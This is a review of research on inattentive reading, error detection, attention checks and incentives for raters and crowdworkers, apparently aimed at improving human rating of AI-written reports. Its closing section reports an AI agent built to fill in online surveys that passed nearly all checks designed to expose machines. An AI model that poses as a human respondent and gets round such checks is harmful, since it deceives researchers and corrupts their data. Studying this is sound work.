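Pan and Rickard discuss two theories that predict different results for unpractised material. In one, searching memory for an answer also activates related facts, which become easier to recall later. In the other, a test creates a separate memory of having retrieved that particular answer, which doesn't help with questions that have different answers. The weak results for unpractised material fit the second theory better, while Hamaker's gains on related questions fit the first better. Both theories could be right if activation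 reaches only the most closely related facts.

For someone designing questions, the strong transfer to inference is more useful than the weak transfer to other passages. A rater who has recalled the size of a trial on page two is more likely to use it on page nine to doubt a claim about rare side effects. A question about the manufacturer would not help with that.

### Quizzes between written passages

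In *The interim test effect*, Wissman, Rawson and Pyc (2011) tested quizzes between sections of a written text instead of a recorded lecture. In five experiments, people read an expository text in sections. One group recalled each section before going on to the next, and the other recalled only the final section.

In all five experiments, the group that had recalled the earlier sections remembered more of the final one. Both groups read the text in the same sections and took the same test on the last one, so the benefit can't come from breaking up the text or from recalling the last section. Other activities between sections did not produce the same gain, and neither did expecting a test more strongly. Wissman and colleagues think people may have switched to better ways of reading, one of the explanations researchers have offered for the forward testing effect in lectures.

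This result is more encouraging than the prequestion results, because the final section was new to everyone. The type of quiz may be part of the reason. A list of specific questions gives readers a reason to concentrate on some parts of the next section and skim the rest, but a request to write down everything from a section doesn't, because it singles out no fact. Jing and colleagues also used free recall with their public health lecture and found large learning gains. The breadth of the quiz can't be the whole explanation, however, since Szpunar and colleagues found large gains with six short questions after each part.

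Free recall would also suit reports that a company wants rated only once, because nobody has to write questions. Somebody would still have to mark the answers for raters to learn what they had missed, and free recall takes longer than ticking a box.

Dividing a text into shorter sections may help somewhat on its own. Forrin, Mills and colleagues (2021), in *TL;DR*, asked readers whether their minds had wandered and, if so, whether they had meant to let them, and found more unintentional mind wandering with longer sections. Shorter sections may leave less time for attention to slip unnoticed before the next break. This suggests that an interface could reduce some lapses by showing less text at a time, though this would also make it harder for a rater to compare distant passages.

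A fair test of quizzes in a rating interface should have the comparison group read the same short sections, with a plain "continue" button between them.

### Inferring attention from test scores

Most of the experiments on printed questions did not use thought probes. The researchers often explain a gain in learning by saying that the question drew attention to the relevant material. St. Hilaire and colleagues object that this explanation comes close to restating the result unless it also explains why questions have this effect. They also note that the few studies that measured attention during learning had conflicting results.

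Embedded questions can raise test scores without reducing mind wandering. Readers may drift just as often but go back and reread when a question exposes a gap in their understanding. They may concentrate just as hard as they would without questions, but on different sentences. Or recalling an answer may strengthen their memory of something they had already understood on first reading.

Reading times help a little, because they show which sentences people spent longer on. But a reader can spend a long time on a sentence without taking it in. Franklin and colleagues' students took longer over each sentence when reading aloud, yet reported more mind wandering.

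Less mind wandering can't explain most of the gain on content the questions asked about, because mind wandering is only weakly related to comprehension. The correlation was −0.23 in studies that probed readers for mind wandering, so mind wandering would have to fall by more than two standard deviations to produce a gain of 0.54 standard deviations. Most of the gain probably comes from readers finding the answers and remembering them.

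Memory for content that the questions did not cover is a better test of whether questions reduce lapses of attention, because a wandering mind misses questioned and unquestioned sentences alike. But if questions reduce mind wandering about as much as quizzes in lectures seem to, the same correlation predicts a gain of only about 0.07 on that content. The pooled gain of 0.04 for prequestions is therefore consistent with either a modest improvement in attention or none.

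The lecture experiments, in which learning and reported mind wandering sometimes changed separately, are another reason not to infer attention from test scores.

### Questions triggered by eye movements

Printed questions appear at fixed points, whether or not the reader needs one. *Zone Out No More* (2017), by Sidney D'Mello, Caitlin Mills and their colleagues, describes software designed to ask questions only when a reader's mind has wandered. The software uses an eye-tracker to estimate whether the reader is still taking in the text. When it detects a likely lapse, it asks a question about the text and, if necessary, encourages the reader to reread the passage.

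D'Mello, Mills and colleagues used a yoked control group, in which each person is paired with someone who has the working software. If the software interrupts its user on pages 6, 15 and 31, the paired reader gets the same interruptions on the same pages, wherever their own eyes have been. Both read the same text and answer the same questions, so any difference between them comes from timing the interruptions to the reader's own eye movements. Comparing the software with uninterrupted reading would show only that questions and rereading help.

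In an experiment with 104 participants, the software made up for some of the comprehension that readers lose through mind wandering (d = 0.47), but only under specific conditions. The result is promising for a first experiment, but it needs repeating because an effect confined to some conditions is more likely to be due to chance than one that appears across the whole experiment.

Mills, Gregg and colleagues (2021) tested a later version in *Eye-Mind Reader*, again with a yoked control group. They measured comprehension straight after reading and at least a week later. Readers whose interruptions followed their own lapses did better than the control group on the delayed test, but not on the immediate one.

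A student preparing for an exam wants a gain that lasts a week. Raters usually score a report within minutes of finishing it and may never think about it again, so the immediate test better resembles their work. On that test, the software gave no advantage over the same questions timed for another reader.

The detector is also imperfect, since it infers a mental state from eye movements. Some of its questions will interrupt attentive readers, and it will miss some lapses. Both kinds of error make the two groups more alike and shrink the measured benefit, so a better detector might help more. The yoked comparison doesn't show how much the questions and rereading help on their own, because both groups had them. A company could get whatever benefit they provide without installing eye-trackers.

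## Finding errors in a text: experiments that measured detection

A rater can remember reading that a trial had 400 patients and still miss that the real number was 40. Experiments that count the errors people find come from several fields, including research on proofreading, trick questions and translation, and the errors vary greatly from one experiment to another.

Errors in a report can be sorted roughly into surface errors (spelling and grammar), factual errors (false statements) and logical errors (contradictions, or conclusions that don't follow). *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* reports that early research consistently found misspellings easier to detect than errors of grammar or meaning. A reader can spot a misspelling within a single word but must combine several words or sentences to find the other errors. Background noise makes people worse at finding errors that depend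 on context, but not at finding misspellings. A remedy that helps readers find typing errors may therefore do little to help them find false claims. Finding errors of meaning takes more attention, so there is reason to hope that remedies for mindless reading would help, but finding many of these errors also takes knowledge that a reader may not have.

### Deadlines and pay for each error found

For more than twenty years, the best-known experiment on paid proofreading was by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002). Sixty people had three weeks to proofread three ten-page texts, each with 100 spelling and grammar mistakes. They were to earn ten cents for every mistake they found and lose a dollar for every day they were late. According to the paper, people who had to hand in one text a week averaged 136 corrections, and people with a single deadline at the end averaged 71.

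Those numbers are no longer reliable. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, analysed a data file that another researcher had received from Ariely's email address in 2006. In the single-deadline group, 18 of the 20 people matched another participant's number of corrections exactly on all three texts. People who did well on one text were hardly more likely to do well on another. The two groups differed by 2.5 standard deviations, which is more than men and women differ in height. Simonsohn and his colleagues believe that the data were "severely tampered with or fabricated".

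*Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, as Retraction Watch reported in *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted after sleuths find signs of data tampering* (2026). Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, asked for the retraction and accepts that the results are false. Ariely has said that the data cannot be trusted and that he is not sure how this happened.

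The reanalysis followed a failed replication. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, recruited 124 people through a university. They doubled the pay to 20 cents per mistake and the late penalty to two dollars a day, and planted 100 mistakes in each text of 2,000 to 2,400 words. Some people had weekly deadlines, some chose their own and some had only the final one. The deadlines made no detectable difference to how many mistakes people found, how late they were or how much they earned. Hyndman and Bisin had found virtually the same results a year earlier in a nearly identical experiment with 120 people. With about 40 people per group, either experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, so deadlines may still help a little.

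Everyone in these experiments earned money for each mistake they found, so the results don't show whether pay helps people find more. A bonus of this size doesn't keep people working, though. Even in the group that handed in the most work, only 52 per cent of the texts were submitted, and only about 50 of the 124 people submitted all three. The texts were part of the problem, since they came from a program that generates imitation postmodern prose, which Hyndman and Bisin describe as frustrating to read. Prose without a real argument can't contain a meaningful false claim or contradiction, so the experiment tested only the detection of surface errors.

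Among raters who finished, each extra ten minutes they reported spending on a text was associated with finding about 2.7 more mistakes out of 100. Finding more mistakes probably also made raters take longer, because they had to type out every correction with its line number. The result therefore doesn't show that making raters spend ten more minutes would lead them to find 2.7 more mistakes.

Some people were also consistently better than others. The number of mistakes a person found in one text correlated at 0.79 or higher with the number they found in another, and the correlation stayed above 0.66 when Hyndman and Bisin counted only people who submitted all three texts. It isn't clear whether the better proofreaders were more able or just tried harder. Either way, an employer could learn a lot from a single test about who finds surface errors, and might gain more from that than from rearranging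 deadlines.

### Questions with a false premise

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although many of them know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. It is a small-scale version of the rater's problem, because the reader has the knowledge to reject a false detail but doesn't use it.

In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) tested whether money helps people notice errors. They gave people 40 general-knowledge questions, half of which contained a false detail. Each question had four options: the answer that would be right if the detail were true, a wrong answer, "can't say" (later reworded as "This question can't be answered in this form") and "don't know". The instructions explained that some questions had no answer.

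In two experiments without bonuses, people accepted the false detail about half the time. Lack of knowledge explains little of this. Afterwards, the researchers asked 200 online workers for the true details, such as who built the ark. Counting only the questions whose answers each worker knew lowered the acceptance rate from 54 to 52 per cent.

Two further experiments with 613 students added financial incentives. One group had no bonus. A second group gained 15 cents for each correct answer and lost 15 cents for each incorrect one, for a maximum of €6. A third group gained or lost 30 cents per answer, for a maximum of €12. Students lost nothing for answering "don't know".

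| Average per student | No bonus | Up to €6 | Up to €12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False details accepted, out of 20 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| False details caught, out of 20 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| "Don't know" on questions with a false detail | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Sound questions called unanswerable, out of 20 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The students with the largest bonus accepted about one false detail fewer than those with none (d = 0.21). Speckmann and Unkelbach put the cost of that one answer at around €4 per student. But the students didn't catch significantly more false details. Most of the change came from their choosing "don't know" more often, which was the safe answer when a mistake cost money. Sensitivity, calculated from the group averages, also hardly differed. It was about 1.06 without a bonus and 1.12 with the largest one.

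A rater on a similar pay scheme might become quicker to say "I'm not sure" without getting better at spotting errors. That would help somewhat, since a company can send doubtful claims to a specialist, but it is a much smaller gain than people usually hope for from a bonus. The students also had only one short sentence to examine at a time. The researchers conclude that the illusion comes more from how people match what they read against memory than from laziness.

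Their preferred explanation is the partial-matching hypothesis, in which people compare only part of a sentence with what they know and accept it if enough of it fits. Moses fits well enough because he is another biblical figure. Erickson and Mattson, who first described the illusion in 1981, found that people had little trouble noticing the error when Nixon replaced Moses. On this account, the errors readers are most likely to miss in a report are the ones that resemble the truth, such as a neighbouring year or a drug from the same family.

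The form of the question also matters. Erickson and Mattson found that people accepted the false detail 52 per cent of the time when they answered ordinary questions. When the researchers turned each question into a true-or-false statement that began with the doubtful name, the rate fell to 27 per cent. Because the experiment changed both the position of the name and the task, it doesn't show which change caused the drop. It does suggest that people are better at catching a false detail when they have to judge it than when they are answering a question about something else.

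Reder and Kusbit (1991) tested whether people notice the name Moses and answer the question they think the experimenter meant. They told some people to take every question literally and others to ignore small slips. If people were noticing the false names and overlooking them, the literal instruction should have been easier to follow. People found it harder, and they still answered around a third of the distorted questions as if the names were correct.

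After failing to weaken such illusions, Speckmann (2022) proposed in his doctoral thesis that researchers combine motivation with teaching people how to avoid them. This seems sensible, because people can't use a method they don't know, even if they are paid to.

### Telling readers to check the facts

Telling readers to look for false statements is among the easiest remedies to apply, and Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013) provide some of the most relevant evidence on it in *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*. They used a 19-page kidnapping story of roughly 7,000 words, in which the characters discuss everyday topics. Eight of the characters' claims were false, such as that brushing one's teeth often leads to gum disease, and eight were accurate. In a separate check, students who saw the true and false versions of each claim side by side picked the true one 92 per cent of the time.

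Twenty-eight students at Northwestern University received a pencil and instructions to correct any statement they thought inaccurate. On average, they edited 4.25 of the eight false claims, or 53 per cent, and individual students caught anywhere from none to all eight. The side-by-side check shows that students generally knew more than this, so most of the misses were probably failures to apply knowledge.

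They also made about 17 edits each, but only five or six concerned the 16 claims. Many of the others tidied up spelling, grammar or style, although their instruction was to correct facts. This is a hazard for raters because fixing commas feels like careful work.

In a second version of the experiment, 96 students either corrected errors, only highlighted them or just read. Those who corrected errors marked an average of 5.7 of the eight false claims (71 per cent), and those who highlighted them marked 4.9 (61 per cent), a difference that could be due to chance. Across these two groups, students marked about 0.7 of the eight accurate claims, which gives a sensitivity of roughly 1.8. Sensitivity in the first version was about 1.1, although some of the marks students made on accurate claims in that version may have been changes of wording.

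For the second version of the story, the researchers removed the sentences that argued for each claim. In the first version, a character who said that tooth-brushing was harmful went on to cite a newspaper article and explain that people scrub too hard. In the second, the character only made the claim. Detection among students who corrected errors rose from 53 to 71 per cent, which may mean that supporting arguments make false claims harder to notice. This is only a hint, because different students took part and the second story was about 1,500 words shorter. The possibility is worrying for people who read AI-written reports, which rarely make a claim without some supporting explanation.

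Rapp and colleagues did not ask the students who just read to mark anything, so we don't know how many false claims those students noticed. A true-or-false test afterwards suggests that the instruction to correct errors helped. Students who had just read were wrong about 20 per cent of the topics that the story had misrepresented and 9 per cent of those it had described accurately. For students who had corrected errors, the figures were 9 and 10 per cent respectively, so on average the false claims did not mislead them.

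That protection did not extend to claims the fact-checkers had missed. They gave wrong answers on about 4 per cent of the false claims they had marked and 27 per cent of those they had not, and the second rate was no better than that of students who had only read the text. Part of the gap must reflect knowledge, since a student who knows that seat belts save lives will both mark the false claim and answer correctly. But the result gives little support to the idea that being told to check makes readers more sceptical in general, because the benefit seems limited to the claims they mark.

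The students who corrected errors spent 24 minutes on the story, compared with just under 20 for those who only read it. In an analysis that controlled for reading time, the extra four and a half minutes did not explain all of the benefit.

Warning readers about errors seems to work much less well than giving them a task. Rapp and colleagues review earlier experiments in which warnings about possible inaccuracies, before or after reading, did not stop people from repeating false statements later. Presenting the text more slowly or having people read it several times didn't help either, and pointing out the possible inaccuracies sometimes made people rely on them more. Asking readers to press a key whenever they noticed an error helped only slightly. These experiments all measured what people believed or repeated afterwards, which shows only indirectly whether they noticed the errors. Still,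 they suggest that a line at the top of a rating task saying "this report may contain mistakes" will achieve little unless raters also have to do something about the mistakes.

### Reading aloud and text-to-speech

Reading aloud seems to help people find mistakes, though whether it reduces mind wandering is unsettled. In *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading (but Using Sans Forgetica Font Does Not)*, Cushing and Bodner (2022) compared proofreading aloud with proofreading silently. They also tested Sans Forgetica, a typeface designed to be slightly hard to read in the hope that the extra effort would make people process the words more thoroughly. Only reading aloud improved proofreading.

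The Learning Scientists, a group that promotes research on learning, describe the experiment in *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (2022). They report that participants rated the two ways of reading as equally good before the task and again afterwards, even though they had performed much better on the passages they read aloud. Raters left to choose their own method would therefore have no reason to read aloud, which is slower.

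The two findings on reading aloud are compatible. A person can voice a sentence while thinking about something else, as the readers in Franklin and colleagues' experiment did, but must still turn each printed word into sound. That is enough to make them stumble on a missing "not" or a doubled "the", but much less likely to make them notice a wrong date, which is as easy to pronounce as the right one. Roberts and colleagues' finding that reading aloud helped people remember a passage's wording more reliably than it helped them understand it supports this.

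Silent readers also sound words out internally, and this affects which mistakes they find. In three proofreading experiments, Harris and Perfetti (2016, *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*) found that people noticed spelling errors more reliably in stressed syllables than in unstressed ones, but only when they were also reading to understand. A reader's purpose can therefore change which errors they notice, even when the task is to find errors. Raters nearly always read to understand and to find faults at the same time.

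Text-to-speech software might bring some of the same benefit without the effort of reading aloud. In the experiment closest to rating work, Brockmann, Wiesinger and Ciobanu (2022), at the University of Vienna, had university students mark the errors in a machine translation of a creative text, with and without text-to-speech. Students who heard the text missed fewer errors, but they also marked more correct passages as errors.

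Those two results are hard to interpret. Suppose a rater who used to flag 60 per cent of the errors and 5 per cent of the correct sentences now flags 70 and 8 per cent. Sensitivity (d′) is about 1.9 in both cases, so the rater is more willing to flag sentences but no better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. A synthetic voice might cause that shift by making correct sentences seem odd.

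### Questions in the text

The experiments on printed questions reviewed by Hamaker and by St. Hilaire and colleagues measured learning, so they don't show whether questions help readers notice errors. The closest evidence from misinformation research is discouraging. Rapp and colleagues describe two experiments in which people had to recall the correct facts, a kind of prequestion, either a week before or just before reading false versions of them. This did not make people better at giving the correct facts or judging related statements afterwards.

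Recalling a fact beforehand may be different from using it at the right moment. Fact-checkers in Rapp and colleagues' experiments were protected from a false claim only when they marked it, and answering a question three pages earlier doesn't require readers to do that.

Ordinary comprehension questions can also reinforce errors, because they ask what the text says. If a report wrongly says that a trial had 400 patients, a reader who answers "400" is marked correct and has practised the wrong number. People seldom check the premise of a question they are trying to answer (the Moses illusion), so if a question-writer or a program builds a question on a mistake in the report, the rater may well take the mistake for granted.

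A question can instead ask readers to compare details, such as whether the number of patients in the summary matches the number in the table. That would probably lead them to any error there, but only because a person or program had already chosen that spot. The more interesting test is whether such questions make people check the rest of the report more closely.

An experiment could plant eight errors in a long report and ask questions about only four of them. One group would answer comprehension questions, another would answer comparison questions, and a third would press a "continue" button at the same points. All three would mark errors as they read, and the main measure would be how many of the four errors without questions each reader found. In Rapp and colleagues' experiments, the number of false claims that students found had a standard deviation of around two out of eight. If the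 spread were similar in proportion, the experiment would need about 64 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, or one more error found in every two reports.

### Planted errors with feedback

People who search X-rayed luggage for weapons miss a larger share of them when weapons are rare. This seems to happen largely because people who almost never find a weapon become less willing to report one. Airport security systems counter this by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags and telling the screener afterwards that the image was a test. Screeners then find a weapon from time to time and learn when they have missed one.

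Readers may also miss more errors when errors are rare. Experimenters plant errors far more densely than they occur in most reports. Hyndman and Bisin's texts had a mistake every 20 to 24 words, and Schad and colleagues' school stories had one about every 365 words. Rapp and colleagues' first story had one false claim in about 900 words, and readers found a little over half of them. A rater may read several reports without meeting a serious error, and may find a smaller share of such errors than readers did in any of these experiments.

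Planting errors would give raters a reason to keep looking, but the most likely effect is again a change in how willing they are to object. A rater might go from flagging 60 per cent of errors and 5 per cent of sound sentences to flagging 70 and 8 per cent. In a report with four real errors and 200 sound sentences, that rater would on average find 0.4 more errors and raise six more false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how easily someone else can dismiss a false alarm. Telling raters about their false alarms as well as their misses should limit the extra false alarms, and might teach them something about what real errors look like.

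Planting realistic errors in text is harder than planting pictures of guns in images of luggage, because the errors that occur naturally vary a great deal. If the planted ones are mostly typing errors or absurd dates, raters will learn to look for those. The students who edited spelling when they should have been checking facts suggest how easily that happens. A planted error can also spoil the rating itself, unless the software reveals and removes it before the rater gives a score.

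### Remedies by kind of error

The table lists the results by kind of error. An empty cell means these experiments gave no result for that combination. Translation errors don't fit neatly into any column, so they appear with the surface errors.

| Remedy | Surface errors | Factual errors | Logical errors | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for right answers | | Fewer false details accepted, no significant rise in those caught | | Speckmann and Unkelbach |
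| Deadlines | No detectable effect | | | Hyndman and Bisin |
| Instruction to correct or highlight false claims | | 53 to 71% found, with no figure for plain readers; fewer false beliefs afterwards | | Rapp and colleagues |
| Reading aloud | Better proofreading | | | Cushing and Bodner |
| Text-to-speech | Fewer errors missed, more false alarms | | | Brockmann and colleagues |
| Questions in the text | | | | |
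| Planted errors with feedback | | | | |

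## Courses, online surveys and paid annotation: studies outside the laboratory

Most of the laboratory sessions lasted an hour or two, so a remedy that worked in them might fail once people got used to it. Students take quizzes for whole semesters, and researchers who run online surveys or pay strangers to label data have dealt for years with inattentive people working at home.

### Quizzes over a whole course

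*Testing (Quizzing) Boosts Classroom Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) pooled 222 classroom studies with 48,478 students. In a typical study, one group took short quizzes during a course, another took none or fewer, and both sat the same exam at the end. One teacher gave a five-week summer class two short-answer questions a day, followed by a few minutes of feedback, and these students got higher marks in the final exam than a class that had taken only three exams all term.

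Across all the studies, quizzes raised results by g = 0.50, though the gain varied a good deal with the circumstances.

| What differed between studies | Gain from quizzes (g) |
|---|---|
| Other students did nothing extra | 0.61 |
| Other students restudied the material | 0.33 |
| Other students used another active method, such as concept maps | 0.10 |
| Exam covered what the quizzes had asked | 0.51 |
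| Exam covered other material | 0.32 |
| Quizzes came with corrective feedback | 0.54 |
| Quizzes came without it | 0.37 |
| Quizzes came before class | 0.19 |
| Quizzes came after class | 0.54 |
| Quizzes in a single class | 0.39 |
| Quizzes for more than a semester | 0.62 |

Quizzes don't seem to lose their effect over time, since the longest courses had the largest gains. Long courses also give students more practice on the exam material, so the trend doesn't prove that students kept paying attention. But if they had learned to click through the quizzes without thinking, the gains should have been smaller in longer courses.

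The gain of 0.32 on material the quizzes didn't cover is much larger than the 0.04 that St. Hilaire and colleagues found for prequestions in laboratory-style experiments. Part of the difference must come from what students do between classes. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which quizzes increased attendance and got students to read the textbook before class. Raters have no class to attend or textbook to read, so the laboratory figure is probably the better guide for them.

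The figure of 0.10 means that quizzes hardly beat other methods that make students work with the material, such as concept maps, notes or summaries. Raters who have to write a few sentences justifying their score already work with the material in a similar way, so a quiz might add little.

Nearly all of these studies measured exam results, so they provide little evidence on whether students' minds wandered less. Pachai's study of a live course, however, sampled students' thoughts, and two quiz questions spread through each lecture made no difference to the total amount of mind wandering.

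### When keen students answer more questions

Teachers can make students take a quiz, but readers of online course material can usually skip the questions, and many probably would. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in which people restudied one passage, took a test on another, and then chose how to review a third. Most chose to restudy, although those who chose the test remembered more two days later.

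Logs from courseware, the software that presents a course's text, videos and practice questions, show that students who answer more questions learn more, but those students may simply be keener. Ken Koedinger and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested this explanation in *Is the Doer Effect a Causal Relationship?* (2016). They reasoned that a keen student answers more questions throughout a course, so if keenness explained the whole difference, practice in unit three would predict results on unit five about as well as practice in unit five did. Practice in the same unit predicted results better. Across four courses with more than 12,500 students, answering questions was about six times as strongly associated with learning as reading was.

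The method accounts for students who are keen on everything, but not for interests that change from unit to unit. A student fascinated by memory will do more of the exercises on memory, and would have learned more about it even without them. Rachel Van Campenhout and colleagues have since reported the same pattern in other courses, but they work for VitalSource, which sells courseware with embedded questions, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence. A randomised experiment that switched the questions off for half the students in each unit would be better still.

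### Attention checks

An attention check is an item that only someone who has read the instructions answers correctly. A survey might show a paragraph about hobbies that ends by telling the reader to ignore the question below and click on the title. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) introduced the method under the name "instructional manipulation check". They were worried about satisficing, or settling for the first acceptable answer to save effort. People who satisfice add noise to the results, so an experiment needs more participants.

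Pass rates on attention checks vary widely. The Psychonomic Society's *High quality MTurk data* describes an experiment by Peer and colleagues on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Among workers whose earlier employers had approved more than 95 per cent of their work, 97 per cent passed the checks. Within this group, workers who received checks gave answers no better or worse than those who didn't.

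Fewer than a third of ordinary respondents passed a check in a Mexican survey reported in *Forcing respondents of online surveys to slow down* (Revilla, Ochoa and colleagues, 2014). The survey tested an idea from Kapelner and Chandler (2010), who had tried two ways of slowing down Mechanical Turk workers. One disabled the "continue" button for a while. The other, called Kapcha, also made the words fade in at 250 words a minute, so that nobody could jump ahead to the answers. Both methods improved the quality of answers somewhat, but more people quit, and both effects were larger with Kapcha. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from impatient people leaving.

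Revilla and colleagues, two of whom worked for the company that ran the survey panel, added a version that showed each page in blocks, with the question first and the answer options later. The table gives their results for the groups with a fixed speed of 250 words a minute, which had 200 to 250 people each.

| | Usual pages | Minimum time per page | Text in blocks | Text character by character |
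|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time (minutes) | 23 | 33 | 33 | 34 |
| Passed the attention check | 24% | 34% | 3% | 8% |
| Never gave one answer to a whole set of questions | 90% | 92% | 94% | 97% |
| Quit before the end | 35% | 40% | 30% | 31% |
| Complained about the speed | 8% | 29% | 32% | 41% |

The two lowest pass rates were an unintended result of the page design. The check sat in a grid that asked for five choices in each column, but in the block and character versions the next column appeared after a single choice, which encouraged people to move on early. A pass rate can reflect a page's layout as much as the reader's attention. Anyone who builds a check into a rating tool should first test it on people who are certainly reading.

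Apart from that, slowing people down helped a little. Fewer of them gave the same answer to every question in a set, and they contradicted themselves slightly less often. The display added about ten minutes to a 23-minute survey, although it enforced a minimum of only 14 minutes, so it evidently slowed careful respondents as well as careless ones. More than half of the people who could adjust the speed found 250 words a minute too fast at first. Revilla and colleagues also warn that panel members may have put up with the display because it was a one-off, and might not keep making the effort if every survey used it. The same could happen with raters, who would see it every day.

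A gentler approach is to prompt only respondents who answer implausibly fast. In web surveys, such prompts have slowed respondents down without noticeably increasing the number who quit, and in one experiment they also reduced careless answers later in the questionnaire.

An attention check might also change how people read what comes next. Hauser and Schwarz (2015) found that people did better on trick reasoning problems just after an attention check, presumably because it had warned them to expect traps. The effect seems narrow, since Hauser et al. (2016) found that seeing a check first did not weaken context effects, in which the wording or order of earlier questions sways later answers. Some suspicion would be welcome in a rater, but these experiments used short questions, and none shows that the suspicion would last through a twelve-page report.

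### Gold questions

Companies that pay people to label data usually check their work with gold questions, which are items with known answers mixed in among the real ones. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), workers sorted quotations from interviews about vaccination. The gold questions were four quotations on which earlier annotators had agreed strongly.

Four is a small number. Suppose a company wants to keep workers who are right 90 per cent of the time and drop those who are right 60 per cent of the time. If each answer is independent, the chance that a worker gets exactly k of n gold questions right is

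C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where p is the worker's accuracy and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n. Adding up these chances for every score that passes gives the following error rates.

| Gold questions | Score needed | 90% workers wrongly dropped | 60% workers wrongly kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 5% | 48% |
| 10 | 8 | 7% | 17% |
| 20 | 16 | 4% | 5% |

A test needs about 20 questions to keep both errors, passing poor workers and failing good ones, near 5 per cent. If one worker in five is poor and answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, poor workers make up 11 per cent of those who pass a four-question test and about 1 per cent of those who pass a 20-question test.

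Twenty gold questions are cheap when each takes ten seconds. But if each item is a report that takes half an hour to rate, 20 gold reports take ten hours of paid work, and if only one report in ten is gold, the company has to pay for 100 hours before it can judge the rater. Asking several gold questions about each report would speed this up, but a rater who stops paying attention for three pages may fail every question on those pages, so they provide less evidence about the rater than the same number spread over separate reports.

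Gold questions chosen because everyone agrees on the answer tend to be easy, so a worker can pass them while doing badly on harder ones.

Cheap online annotation can become expensive when many workers do it poorly. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid 41 online workers to judge examples of the pronoun "they" but had to discard the answers of 23. This raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33, compared with $68.75 for students recruited locally.

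Data quality depends heavily on where workers are recruited. Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson (2021) had people play simple games for money, including some where the selfish choice was also the best one for everybody, so any other choice suggested inattention. Such noisy behaviour made up 60 per cent of the observations on Mechanical Turk, 19 per cent on Prolific (a rival site for recruiting research participants) and 14 per cent among students in a laboratory. Choosing the right site may improve a company's data more than any change to the interface.

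### Bonuses for online workers

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 planted spelling errors. Some workers could earn another dollar if they found 75 per cent of the errors that other workers had found. Workers offered this bonus found 1.3 more errors on average than workers offered no bonus.

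Workers who automatically received an extra dollar found 1.3 more errors than those paid only the basic 50 cents, the same gain as workers who had to reach a target to earn the dollar. Fewer than half of the workers with a target earned the bonus, so their pay averaged $0.97, against $1.50 for those who got it automatically. Each additional error therefore cost about 36 cents with the target and 77 cents without it.

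It seems odd that unconditional money should improve work, and Ho and colleagues explain it through workers' fear of rejection. Employers on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for poor work, which also damages the worker's reputation. When the researchers promised to pay the basic fee to anyone who found a single error, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer errors. They describe a worker as choosing the quality of work, q, that gives the highest value of

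base pay × P(base pay given q) + bonus × P(bonus given q) − cost of effort at q

The probabilities are the worker's own guesses. A guarantee makes the first probability 1 whatever the quality of the work, so it removes a reason to try hard. A larger payment gives the worker more to lose from rejection, even if the employer never mentions quality.

The other results fit this formula fairly well. A five-cent bonus had no effect because it was too small to justify the effort. Offering a bonus only to workers who found every error that others had found did not clearly work better than paying no bonus, perhaps because some workers gave up. Targets of 25 and 75 per cent worked about equally well, though the gain at 25 per cent was not quite statistically significant.

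Workers given a target of 25 per cent of the errors found 1.9 more than those given a target of "at least 5", although there were 20 errors and the two targets were practically the same. The workers didn't know how many errors there were, and may have assumed that a quarter meant more than five. People seem to take a low fixed number as a sign that little is expected of them, so an instruction to "find at least three problems" in a report could backfire.

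Pay also helped when workers had to decide whether pairs of pictures were identical, but did little when they copied out handwriting or transcribed short clips of accented speech. Nearly everyone could read the handwriting, and workers got 95 per cent of the words right before any bonus. They got only 75 per cent right when transcribing speech, but offering a dollar did not help them make out words they couldn't already understand.

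Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses work on effort-responsive tasks, in which trying harder produces better work. They suggest identifying these tasks with a small trial at fixed pay that checks whether workers who spend longer do better. In the proofreading task, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more errors found, but in the transcription task time made no clear difference.

Their distinction may explain why Speckmann and Unkelbach's bonuses increased the number of spelling errors people found but hardly increased the number of false details they caught. Rereading carefully helps people find a misspelling but doesn't give them a fact they lack. Extra effort probably improves the checking of a report when raters can look things up or compare two passages, and helps much less when they have to rely on what they already know. Ho and colleagues also counted only the true errors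 that workers reported, so their result doesn't show whether the bonus increased false alarms.

Older experiments had been discouraging. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared fourteen incentive schemes and saw little difference in quality. Ho and colleagues point out that the bonus was only three cents on a base of thirty. Only one of the four schemes that tied pay to performance differed reliably from the control group, and it penalized workers whose answers disagreed with other people's. That would be a poor scheme for rating reports, because a rater who mentioned a flaw that everyone else had missed would lose money.

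### When an AI answers the checks

All of these methods assume that the worker personally answers the question. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in surveys by itself. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of standard checks, which included instructions to follow, logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines. AI systems have improved since then, so passing such checks no longer shows that a person was reading.

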